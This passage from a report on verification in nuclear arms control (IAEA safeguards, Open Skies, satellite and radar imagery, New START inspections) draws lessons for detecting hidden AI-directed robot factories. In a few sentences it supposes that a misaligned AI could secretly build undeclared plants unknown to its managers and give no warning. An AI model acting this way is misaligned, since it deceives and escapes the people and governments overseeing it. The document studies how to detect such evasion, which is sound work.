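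A centrifuge workshop holds no uranium, so material accountancy had never covered it. But suppose a workshop has made 1,000 rotors, and inspectors can find only 850 in declared plants, stores and scrap heaps. The other 150 might be spinning in an undeclared plant. Counting rotors is the closest that nuclear safeguards come to a declaration of robot factories, because the state has to account for the machines that make the dangerous product as well as the product itself.

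The Protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can go to any place on a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can ask to take samples elsewhere in the country, including at places that aren't on any list. If the state can't let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way, for example by letting them sample next door. The state may hide commercial or military secrets from inspectors. The IAEA may not use these visits to routinely check the declarations one by one, so inspectors normally need a question to settle.

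Inspectors learn the most from such a visit by wiping surfaces with cloth, a method the IAEA calls environmental sampling and has used routinely since 1996. Handling uranium spreads dust, and a laboratory can pick out a single particle a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure its isotopes. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with 20% must have come from an enrichment plant. Cleaning rarely removes every particle, as Iran found at Kalaye. But the particles don't reveal how much uranium there was, and they can be carried from one place to another. Inspectors found highly enriched particles at Natanz in 2003, and it took them about two years to conclude that most had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

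Robot factories leave no trace as distinctive as uranium dust. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation. A swab from a secret robot plant might pick up metal dust and solvent, but so would a swab from a car repair shop. The parts of the Additional Protocol that could carry over are the wider declarations and the right to visit places that nobody listed.

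### Who tells inspectors where to look?

Inspectors need to know where a site is before they can swab it for samples. The IAEA has no spies or satellites of its own. It buys commercial satellite images and reads trade records and scientific papers, but according to Baker, it relies heavily on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. Even in North Korea, the agency needed American photographs to find the waste store.

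Satellites are much better at watching a known site than at finding an unknown one. The National Academies panel noted that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons, that ordinary vans could move them, and that detectors can pick up their radiation from at most about 100 metres away. The panel thought the surest way to find a hidden store was to hear about it from someone who knew. It cited Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who described Israel's secret weapons work, and high-level defectors from Iraq and North Korea. It also discussed "societal verification", in which states would make it illegal to take part in a violation, require citizens to report violations, and protect people who reported them.

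Tips come from governments with interests of their own. Israel and the United States didn't tell the IAEA what they knew about the Syrian reactor until after it was destroyed. In early 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, it gave the agency documents purporting to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA's experts checked the documents and found that they were forged, and its director told the Security Council so on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion.

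There would be fewer tips about AI-directed production. A plant run by AI and staffed by robots has few people who could defect, and a misaligned AI's hidden plant might have none. Intelligence agencies also mostly spy on governments, and an agent inside a ministry can't report a factory the ministry doesn't know about. Suppliers, hauliers and the power company would still deal with the plant, but each might see only an ordinary customer.

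### When the government wants the truth

A government that has been deceived by its own company or AI would at least want to help. South Africa, which revealed in March 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs, is the best example of how much a willing government can help. It gave the IAEA a history of the programme, a list of its staff, and permission to go anywhere relevant. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to recalculate its daily output over its whole life. They also sampled the leftover depleted uranium, some 370 tons in about 600 cylinders, and confirmed that it contained substantially more uranium-235 than the official accounts showed. This helped to explain the missing uranium-235.

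Their estimate of the bomb-grade uranium matched South Africa's declaration to within 25 kg, or about 5%, which is still roughly one bomb's worth. For a larger programme, the same methods leave far more material uncertain. The National Academies panel described a way to estimate a reactor's lifetime plutonium output from impurities in its graphite, reportedly to within 2%. At Hanford, the American site whose reactors made 76.4 tons, 2% is about 1.5 tons, or nearly 200 significant quantities.

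After Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, fell in December 2024, the new authorities helped the IAEA's inspectors. In August 2026 inspectors visited the reactor site and a second place that the new authorities had pointed out to them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*. There they found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it as fuel rods, as NTB's *FN avslutter granskning av Syrias hemmelige atomprogram* (2026) reported. The rods are about one full load for a reactor like North Korea's. In September the IAEA's board closed the case after almost two decades, according to Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear*. Farrey (2026) noted in *Syria*, a British statement to the board, that the origin of the material was still unresolved.

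In both countries, though, someone in government knew where to look. If an AI had set up an extra plant without telling anyone, the managers could give inspectors full access and still not know where to send them. The South African audit also depended on old records, and the National Academies panel warned that electronic records may be impossible to authenticate.

### Has the stronger system ever missed anything?

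Baker compared how well verification systems had worked in three fields: the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Russian missile limits, and nuclear tests. Baker found that the strongest system in each field had "zero known major failures", and that these systems caught every known attempt at serious violation, of which there were at most a few. For the spread of weapons, the strongest system is an ordinary safeguards agreement plus the Additional Protocol. The older safeguards repeatedly missed secret plants, although in each case somebody discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. Discovery did not always stop the programme, as North Korea's later nuclear tests showed.

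A few attempts at cheating are too few to show that a verification system works. Suppose three states had tried to cheat under the Protocol and inspectors had caught all three. A system that catches only half of all cheats would still catch all three one time in eight, and one that catches 37% would do so one time in twenty. Three is probably too high, since Baker's "few" covers all three fields. Any undetected cheating would also be missing from the record.

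None of the programmes described above was a clear test of the Protocol. It did not exist when Iraq and North Korea cheated, Syria had not signed it, and Iran signed only after the exposure of Natanz. Fordow comes closest, because Iran applied the Protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006 and the IAEA later found satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004. But Iran says it chose the site for enrichment only in 2007.

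Iran applied the Protocol again from January 2016 to February 2021, and this time inspectors missed something. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, drawing on documents that Israeli agents had stolen in Tehran, named a warehouse in the city's Turquzabad district as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors got there in early 2019, after somebody had removed the contents, and their samples contained processed uranium. The IAEA eventually concluded that Iran had kept undeclared nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there from 2009 to 2018. The store was therefore in Iran's capital for more than two years while the strongest rules applied, and inspectors went there only after another government had named it. The contents were probably left over from a weapons programme that Iran had mostly stopped in 2003, so Baker's word "major" may still hold, but I would not call the record clean.

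Access was slow too. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two other suspect places in Iran, and it did not get into the first until about seven months later, which left ample time to clean a building. Crisis Group, an organisation that studies conflicts, recorded that this visit took place under the Protocol and that inspectors took samples.

The better argument for the Protocol is that states that want to cheat seem to avoid it. No state is known to have built a bomb while applying it, and Iran stopped applying it twice during disputes over its programme. Other governments can see when a state stops applying it, so they get a warning even if inspectors find nothing. A misaligned AI would give no such warning, because it would not be the one signing or leaving agreements.

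### What inspectors lost sight of in Iran

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to its board dated 4 June 2026, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60% uranium-235, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

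Uranium at 60% is also most of the way to bomb grade. Making a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 180 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, when starting from natural uranium, but it can take as few as two or three when starting from 60%. Iran's better centrifuges each do roughly five units a year, so 175 of them could make one significant quantity in under a month, not counting setup time. A secret plant that starts with this stock could be very small. The IAEA doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has, because it has had no access to the workshops that make them since February 2021.

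The strikes also left the agency looking for a plant that Iran had declared. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency admitted in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

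Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites after June 2025, but the agency stopped work again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station. In commercial satellite images, the IAEA has seen vehicles coming and going at the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, a news agency report republished by the American station WDEF, describes similar activity at Natanz and Fordow and says the agency could not confirm its purpose without going in.

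Radio Farda, the Persian-language service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported in September 2026 that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium survived, in the Isfahan tunnels and at Natanz. That belief concerns where the material was last known to be, and officially the agency can give no information on the stockpile's present size, composition or whereabouts. The IAEA used to aim to detect the loss of such material within one month, but it has not checked the stockpile for almost a year and a half. It also says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material until Iran applies the Additional Protocol again.

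Iran's ambassador says the attacks have made safe access impossible, and its president has offered inspections as part of a wider diplomatic deal. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Action there is unlikely because Russia and China oppose it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). At the board's next meeting, in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning, and the IAEA's director said that Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited that quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

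## What could Open Skies flights see, and do satellites now do the same job?

When a state refuses entry, as Iran has at its bombed sites, outsiders often have only pictures taken from above. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states agreed to let one another's aircraft photograph any part of their territory.

President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies to the Soviet Union in 1955, before either country had satellites, and Moscow rejected it as spying. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. NATO countries and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the treaty in 1992. It took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

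### How a flight worked

Each member had to accept a yearly quota of flights, based roughly on its size. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021) lists quotas of 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal. No member could make more flights than it had to accept, or use more than half of another member's quota. Many quotas went partly unused. In 2009 the United States flew 13 missions, 12 of them over Russia.

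*Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) sets a strict timetable. The visiting team had to give at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, including the airport and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. After landing, it handed over a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. The hosts had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, and if the two sides could not agree within eight hours, the visitors could call off the flight. The visitors had to finish the flight within 96 hours of arriving. The hosts therefore knew at least four days ahead that a plane was coming, and a day ahead exactly where it would go.

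Host countries could ask for a different route only for safety or practical reasons, and could not declare any place, including military bases, off limits. But the plane had to fly straight between the points on its flight plan. It could not circle a site or cross its own path, and it had to stay at least 10 km from the border of any country outside the treaty.

The plane was unarmed and could carry four kinds of sensor: cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners that record heat, and radar. The treaty banned equipment for intercepting radio signals. Members could help certify each type of aircraft and its sensors before its first mission, and the hosts could inspect the plane again before each flight. The hosts could insist that the visitors use a plane from the host country. If the visitors brought their own, the hosts could put two officials and an interpreter on board, plus one official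 for each sensor station. Afterwards the hosts received a copy of every image, and any other member could buy copies.

### What 30 centimetres shows

The treaty capped camera resolution at 30 cm, defining resolution as the smallest distance between two objects at which a viewer can tell them apart. Infrared scanners were limited to 50 cm and radar to 3 m. Crews kept within these limits by flying above a minimum height.

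A tank is about 7 m long and 3.6 m wide. If each pixel in an image covers 30 cm, the tank is about 23 pixels long and 12 wide, so an analyst can see the turret and gun and tell the tank from a truck. A humanoid robot is perhaps 50 cm across the shoulders, or less than two pixels, so from above it would look like a person, and a small drone might fill a single pixel.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), members could use the flights to monitor industrial plants, roads and railways, but the sensor limits kept them from recognising sensitive details such as electronic equipment. Photographs of a factory would show its size, its car park, the lorries at its doors and anything stored outside. They would miss most robots and drones, which would be indoors, and would not show what the factory was making, how fast, or whether people or an AI were directing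 the work.

An infrared scanner could have added a little, because a warm roof suggests that the machines below are running. But almost 20 years after the treaty took effect, *Closing the Open Skies* (Kertysova, 2021) was still urging members to install all the permitted types of sensor.

### Disputes and departures

Treaty members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Open Skies* records between 95 and 100 flights in each of 2009, 2011, 2012 and 2013. Even if members had used the whole quota for Russia and Belarus, they would have flown over some part of the two countries only once every nine days on average, and over any particular factory far less often.

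Russia restricted flights in two areas that other members particularly wanted to see. Davis describes both disputes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. One was over Kaliningrad, a heavily militarised piece of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. After a Polish plane flew back and forth over it in 2014, Russia said the flight had endangered airliners and limited later flights there to 500 km. Kaliningrad is about 200 km from end to end, so a plane could cross it two and a half times. Other members said the limit broke the treaty.

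The other dispute concerned Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that Russia recognises as independent states. Russia argued that planes had to stay 10 km from their borders because neither had joined the treaty, and from 2010 it refused flights over the Russian side of that strip. Georgia regards both regions as its own territory, and it banned Russian flights in 2012. The dispute blocked agreement on flight quotas for 2018, so there were no regular flights that year.

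Russia also sometimes refused access at important moments. In April 2014, soon after seizing Crimea, it cancelled an American flight. American officials said Russia wanted to hide military activity near Ukraine. In 2019 it refused a Canadian and American flight over a military exercise, citing safety.

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left that November. It blamed Russia's restrictions, said its satellites took better pictures, and complained that Russian planes were photographing critical American infrastructure. Davis thinks compliance was hard to judge and notes that the State Department's public reports did not formally find Russia in violation until 2018. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to share images with Washington. They refused, and in June 2021 President Putin signed a law to leave the treaty (Isachenkov,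 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). Russia left that December.

The treaty has no end date, and 32 members remained, but it no longer covers Russia, the country most members had joined it to watch. Most of the remaining members were NATO allies, which did not fly over one another. According to Kertysova, Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia had received more than 40% of the quota flights by European members and Canada, but Russia's invasion closed Ukraine's airspace in February 2022.

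### Did satellites make the flights redundant?

The claim that satellites can do the job of Open Skies flights is older than the American withdrawal from the treaty. In 2014 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended putting off an upgrade of the American planes because satellite images were so easy to get.

Satellites did not have sharper images for any physical reason. The finest detail a camera can resolve is roughly

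detail = wavelength of light × distance ÷ width of the lens or mirror

The commercial satellite WorldView-3 orbits at 617 km and has a mirror 1.1 m wide, which gives it a resolution of about 31 cm in visible light. An aircraft flying at 6 km could match that with a lens about 1 cm wide. Open Skies members had to cap the resolution of their aircraft's cameras because a good aerial camera would otherwise have produced sharper images than any satellite.

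Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that in 2010 the best images most analysts could afford had a resolution of about a metre. Several companies now sell images at 25 cm or better. Satellite companies usually quote the width of one pixel, which slightly overstates the sharpness of their images, because a gap one pixel wide often falls across two pixels and blurs. Even so, commercial images are now about as sharp as the treaty allowed. Korda also says that companies with larger fleets can image the whole globe at 50 cm every day, which probably means any place a customer chooses rather than every place.

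| | Open Skies flight | Commercial satellites in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpest photographs | 30 cm, by agreement | 25 cm or better |
| Sharpest heat images | 50 cm, by agreement | about 3.5 m |
| Frequency | up to 42 flights a year over Russia and Belarus | daily, for a chosen site |
| Warning to the country below | at least four days | none, but orbits are predictable |
| Needs that country's consent | yes | no |
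| Who can get the images | every member | whoever the company and its government allow |

Satellites are better for frequent coverage and for surprise, though a government can work out when one will pass. In 1998 Indian engineers preparing a nuclear test did much of their work at night and put their equipment back in place by morning, and American analysts missed the preparations. Larger satellite fleets now leave shorter gaps, which makes such work harder to hide, and this method could never hide a new building. Clouds block satellite cameras, but a plane can fly beneath them if its camera is weak enough to stay within the treaty's resolution limit at that height.

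Heat images are the exception in the table. The sharpest commercial thermal satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 m, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The treaty allowed planes to capture detail seven times finer, perhaps enough to show which part of a factory was running.

The strongest argument for the flights is that both sides accepted the pictures. BITS (2019), a Berlin research centre on security policy, notes that the observing and observed countries both got copies, and that hardly anybody disputed the images' authenticity. A government that bases an accusation on its own spy satellites may have to keep the best pictures secret, and its rival can call the others fake. Korda warns that AI-made forgeries and doctored satellite images will make this problem worse.

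Who controls the images also matters, especially to countries without satellites. In 2001 the American government bought exclusive rights to one company's satellite images of Afghanistan. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to a portal of American commercial satellite images during a war. Under the Open Skies treaty, no member could stop another from buying images taken on the flights.

Satellites have largely replaced the flights for gathering information, and they do not depend on Russia's consent. They have not replaced the shared evidence that the flights produced. Losing that evidence would matter less in a dispute about AI-directed production, because the two sides would probably agree that a photograph showed a large building but disagree about what was happening inside it.

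A government looking for a hidden plant on its own territory can use aircraft without any treaty. It faces no quota, need not give notice, and can fly as low as safety allows. A small example comes from Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre. In spring 2025, photographs from a plane that campaigners had commissioned showed 35. After complaints from residents, xAI began removing the extra ones. The Federation of American Scientists points out that satellite images could have shown the same thing, but somebody would have had to buy them and count the turbines.

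### Three building projects seen from above

Overhead images are most useful during construction, when the ground is open and the site changes from month to month. In July 1983, American analysts found a huge radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, with work already well under way. To keep either side from using early-warning radars to guide a nationwide missile defence, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new ones only along the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres inside the border and faced north-east across Siberia.

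The photographs showed the radar's location and direction but not its purpose, and the Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. American congressmen visited the unfinished building in 1987, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989, six years after the discovery. It then agreed to tear the radar down. The case was fairly strong from the start because the rule concerned features that a satellite could photograph. Satellite photographs would not show whether a factory was following a rule that it must have human managers.

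The Chinese missile silos that independent researchers found in 2021 were much smaller than the radar, but there were hundreds of them. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used a short clip from Chinese state television to locate a missile training area in the desert, where inflatable domes covered silos under construction. The domes kept off the weather and hid the work from satellites, but they stood out in the desert. Korda and others searched for more domes and within a month had found three fields with room for 320 silos. US Strategic Command soon confirmed the finds.

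The researchers could count the silos but not see how many would hold missiles or how many warheads each missile would carry. If every silo held a missile with three warheads, China would have 960 more warheads ready to launch. Or it might fill only some silos, so that an attacker would waste weapons on empty ones. In December 2025 the US Defense Department estimated that China had loaded more than 100 of the silos.

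The search worked because Kristensen had found one example with a distinctive cover. Robot factories look like other factories, and many would look like warehouses. The Federation of American Scientists tells readers to treat a large building surrounded only by lorries and loading bays as a warehouse rather than a data centre, but a hidden robot plant could look the same.

Data centres are easier to assess because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment often stands outdoors. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses this to estimate the computing power of a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. In the other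 two, the researchers counted and measured the cooling units on four finished buildings and estimated that those buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.

They also looked for signs that the computers were on. In one image, what looked like water vapour hung over a cooling tower. In another, fan blades appeared in a different place in each colour, which happens when they are moving because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. These signs suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

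Photographs could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after sale. They concluded that the site had computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 36,000 and 141,000. Although the upper figure is almost four times the lower, the range is narrow enough to support their main finding, that the site has far less computing power than the largest American one, Colossus 2, which has about 14 times as much.

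The cooling estimate is uncertain. TechSpot, a technology news outlet, reports that Epoch's figures can be off by a factor of two, depending on fan speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a public directory entry for the site, gives 170 megawatts instead of 286 because it leaves out the building that is not yet running and assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use.

The directory also shows how much warning a watcher had. Builders began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Tesla's Shanghai plant took only eight months, which would have given a watcher less than half as much warning. A robot factory also has no outdoor part that tracks its activity as closely as cooling towers do, and floor area, the obvious substitute, is a much looser guide to output.

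Satellite images are also good for checking a builder's claims. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations. The developer may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its planned opening date had also slipped by more than a year.

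Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists news reports, earlier research and satellite images as the ways its researchers discover data centres. High-resolution images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one complete set for China would cost over $140 million even at the lowest price. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 m. A factory for 10,000 humanoid robots a year, at about 10,000 square metres, would fill roughly 100 pixels. That is enough to show a new roof, but an analyst would have to pick it out from all the others.

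### Finding tracks with radar

Radar satellites can help show whether a building is in use. They send out their own radio pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through clouds. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite collects along its path into one image, as sharp as one from a much larger antenna.

Each dot in a radar image records both the strength of the echo and its phase, meaning the point the wave had reached in its cycle when it came back. If a satellite passes along the same path twice and nothing on the ground has moved, the two sets of phases match. Many radar satellites use waves about 3 cm long, so if a stone moves 4 mm further away, the signal's round trip grows by 8 mm, about a quarter of a wave. A lorry driving over gravel shifts thousands of stones by different amounts, which scrambles the phases.

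Analysts measure the match with a number called coherence:

coherence = |Σ a·b*| ÷ √(Σ|a|² × Σ|b|²)

Here a and b are the echoes from the same dot on the two dates, written as complex numbers to record both strength and phase. The star reverses the sign of b's phase, so that equal phases cancel, and the sums run over a small patch of neighbouring dots. Undisturbed ground scores close to 1, and thoroughly disturbed ground close to 0. On a map of these scores, a track that looks untouched in a photograph can stand out as a dark line. In Korda's example from a military site, a photograph showed only that a road existed, while the radar comparison showed that something had disturbed it between two dates. He thinks the method could help check future arms agreements.

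Coherence also falls when wind moves leaves, rain changes the soil or snow covers the ground, so the method works best in deserts, where China built its silos. It shows that something disturbed the ground, but not whether it was a missile carrier or a delivery van, and paved roads keep no tracks. Radar could therefore expose traffic to a supposedly abandoned mine or a plant at the end of a dirt road, but it would reveal little about a robot factory on an industrial estate with paved roads and daily lorry traffic.

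## What did New START let each side know about the other's missiles?

Analysts could count China's new silos in satellite images but could not tell how many warheads each missile would carry. For about nine years, the United States and Russia could learn this about each other's missiles. Under the New START treaty, signed in April 2010, they exchanged data on their long-range nuclear weapons, inspected each other's bases and promised not to obstruct each other's satellites. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011 and, after one five-year extension, expired on 5 February 2026.

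### What the limits covered

Each country could have at most:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not

A missile counted as deployed if it was in a launcher, which could be a silo, a submarine's launch tube or a truck. The third limit also covered empty launchers, so that neither country could keep hundreds of spare silos ready to fill. Both countries had met all three limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

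New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, though a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Outside estimates of deployed warheads are therefore often higher than the official totals. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites an estimate of about 1,718 for Russia in 2025, which includes weapons stored at bomber bases.

Under New START, the two sides counted the warheads actually on each missile. They had previously assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads under the 1991 START treaty. The New START rule was more accurate but harder to check, because two missiles that looked the same from outside could carry different numbers of warheads.

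### Following one missile

Twice a year, each country gave the other a full list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, usually the serial number from the factory. Between lists, the two countries notified each other of changes, sending about 2,000 notices a year in all.

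The standard forms are in an annex to the treaty that the U.S. Department of Defense publishes. Take a Yars, a Russian solid-fuel missile that travels on a truck. It would have triggered these notices:

| Event | Form | What Russia had to report |
|---|---|---|
| The missile leaves the factory | 9 | Type, identifier, factory and date |
| It reaches a storage site or base | 3 | Identifier, place, date and the new total there |
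| Crews load it into a launcher | 3 | The identifier moves from "non-deployed" to "deployed" |
| It goes away for repair | 3 | The identifier moves back, with its new location |
| Crews fire it in a test | 15 | Planned date, launch area, where the warheads will land, and radio frequencies |
| Or workers destroy it | 21, 22, 23 | Identifier and place, at the planning stage, the start and the finish |

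The first notice was due 48 hours before a missile left the factory, and notices of other changes were due within five days. The launch form has no space for an identifier, so the Americans would have learned which missile it was from a separate form that took it off the list. In 2024 the United States removed six Minuteman missiles from its forces, three by test launch, two by firing the engines on the ground and one by the treaty's destruction procedure.

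Notices were also numbered consecutively each year, and each had a space for the numbers of earlier notices about the same events. The recipient could therefore trace a missile's history and spot a missing notice.

The identifiers made the lists much harder to falsify. Suppose a base declares 50 missiles, but five are away for repair and the hosts replace them with five undeclared missiles. A head count would still come to 50, but an inspector who reads the identifiers would find five that are not on the list. Even one would be evidence of a violation. Verification specialists call this method item accounting.

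### Inside an inspection

Each country could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Up to ten of these could be "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. Up to eight could be "Type Two" inspections, at places such as storage sites, repair plants and former bases, which held only non-deployed weapons or none. Russia had about 35 sites open to inspection, so American teams could visit roughly half of them in a year.

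Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice of their arrival in the country but named the site only after landing. The hosts then had to stop moving weapons in or out of the site. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so that the inspectors could count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. If the hosts said that an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

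The order of these steps mattered because the hosts had to declare a warhead count for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would open. The IAEA's random visits to fuel factories work on the same principle.

The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them in March 2020. The treaty allowed 36 a year in total, or 324 over the nine full years, so they used nearly the whole quota.

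### What are the chances of catching a cheat?

Inspectors could open up to ten missiles a year, out of several hundred. The treaty did not limit the number of warheads on any one missile, so a missile carried "too many" if it carried more than its owner had declared. If a share *p* of the missiles are like this and inspectors open *n* missiles at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

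If 5% of missiles carry too many warheads, each check of a single missile has a 95% chance of missing the violation. The chance that ten checks in one year all miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of detecting it that year is about 40%. Over five years and 50 checks, the chance of detection rises to about 92%.

To see how much a country could gain, suppose it has 400 deployed missiles and puts three extra warheads on each of the illegal ones:

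| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Extra warheads | Chance of catching one in a year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 60 | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 120 | 65% | over 99% |
| 25% | 300 | 94% | over 99% |

Ten checks a year are therefore likely to expose a violation large enough to matter militarily. Sixty extra warheads might well go undetected for a year, but they would be only 4% of the number a country could legally deploy. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to open about 44 missiles to have a 90% chance of catching a violation that small within a year.

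These figures apply if inspectors choose at random and make all ten Type One inspections at missile bases. Real inspectors could do better if satellite images or other intelligence gave them a reason to suspect a particular base, and worse if the hosts could guess where they would go. A visit to a bomber base counted as one of the ten, but inspectors saw no opened missile there.

The five-year figure assumes that the extra warheads stay on the missiles for five years. A country planning a sudden breakout would load them at the last moment. If the extra warheads were in place for only three months, inspectors would open two or three missiles in that time and have about a 12% chance of finding one that carried them.

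Finally, the calculation assumes that the hosts cannot remove extra warheads from a missile before the inspectors open it, and that the inspectors would recognise a violation. A single extra warhead might result from a clerical mistake, but the hosts would have to explain it, and the inspectors would choose their next sites with it in mind.

According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the risk of discovery may deter false declarations. This seems right, since a government would have to accept a 40% chance of exposure every year in return for 60 warheads.

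The chance of detection depends on how many items inspectors open and hardly at all on the total number. Ten checks would give the same 40% chance with a million robots, but 5% of a million is 50,000 robots. A government that suspected one of its own companies could use the same calculation and open far more than ten items.

### Satellites and test flights

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the two countries got most of their information from their own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means, and used the data exchanges and inspections to confirm it. Each therefore promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide weapons from them, as they had in similar promises since 1972. The ban on hiding weapons allowed weather shelters and normal concealment at missile bases, where a truck-launched missile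 spends much of its time in a garage.

Analysts could check satellite photographs and the declared lists against each other. If a photograph showed ten missile trucks at a base where Russia had declared eight, American officials could ask why. Analysts also knew from the lists what they were looking at, so they didn't have to work it out from the pictures.

The countries also exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight, such as its acceleration and when each stage separates. They shared it for an equal number of launches, up to five a year each, and each country chose which of its own launches to include. Telemetry had been essential under the 1991 treaty because it helped show how many warheads a type of missile could release. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads, so sharing telemetry was mostly a gesture of openness.

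### What the United States could still tell without inspections

The two countries agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused. In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, and on 28 February Russia stopped sending data and notices. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin said Russia would not resume participation unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notices in response. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits.

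American officials then had to judge Russia's compliance without inspections, notices or new lists. In its report on 2024, the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far over the limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. It could not certify that Russia was complying, though it did not think the violations threatened national security.

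The doubt arises partly because Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Ordinary maintenance could easily push the total over. For example, if crews unload a submarine's 16 missiles, each with four warheads, before a long refit, the count falls by 64, then rises by 64 when they reload them. With notices from Russia, the Americans would have known when this happened. They could still watch submarines come and go by satellite, but they could no longer open a missile and count its warheads.

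The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the United States reached its judgement about a possible small excess entirely through national technical means, and takes this as a sign that satellites and other sensors can be very capable. They can be, but in this case they supported no firmer conclusion than "may have exceeded". The State Department said that inspections and data would have reduced its uncertainty without removing it.

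The Americans also had a good starting point, with nine years of inspections and twelve years of data, and Russia was replacing its missiles slowly. Old data would be much less useful for estimating a stock of robots that doubled every year.

### Expiry and the talks since

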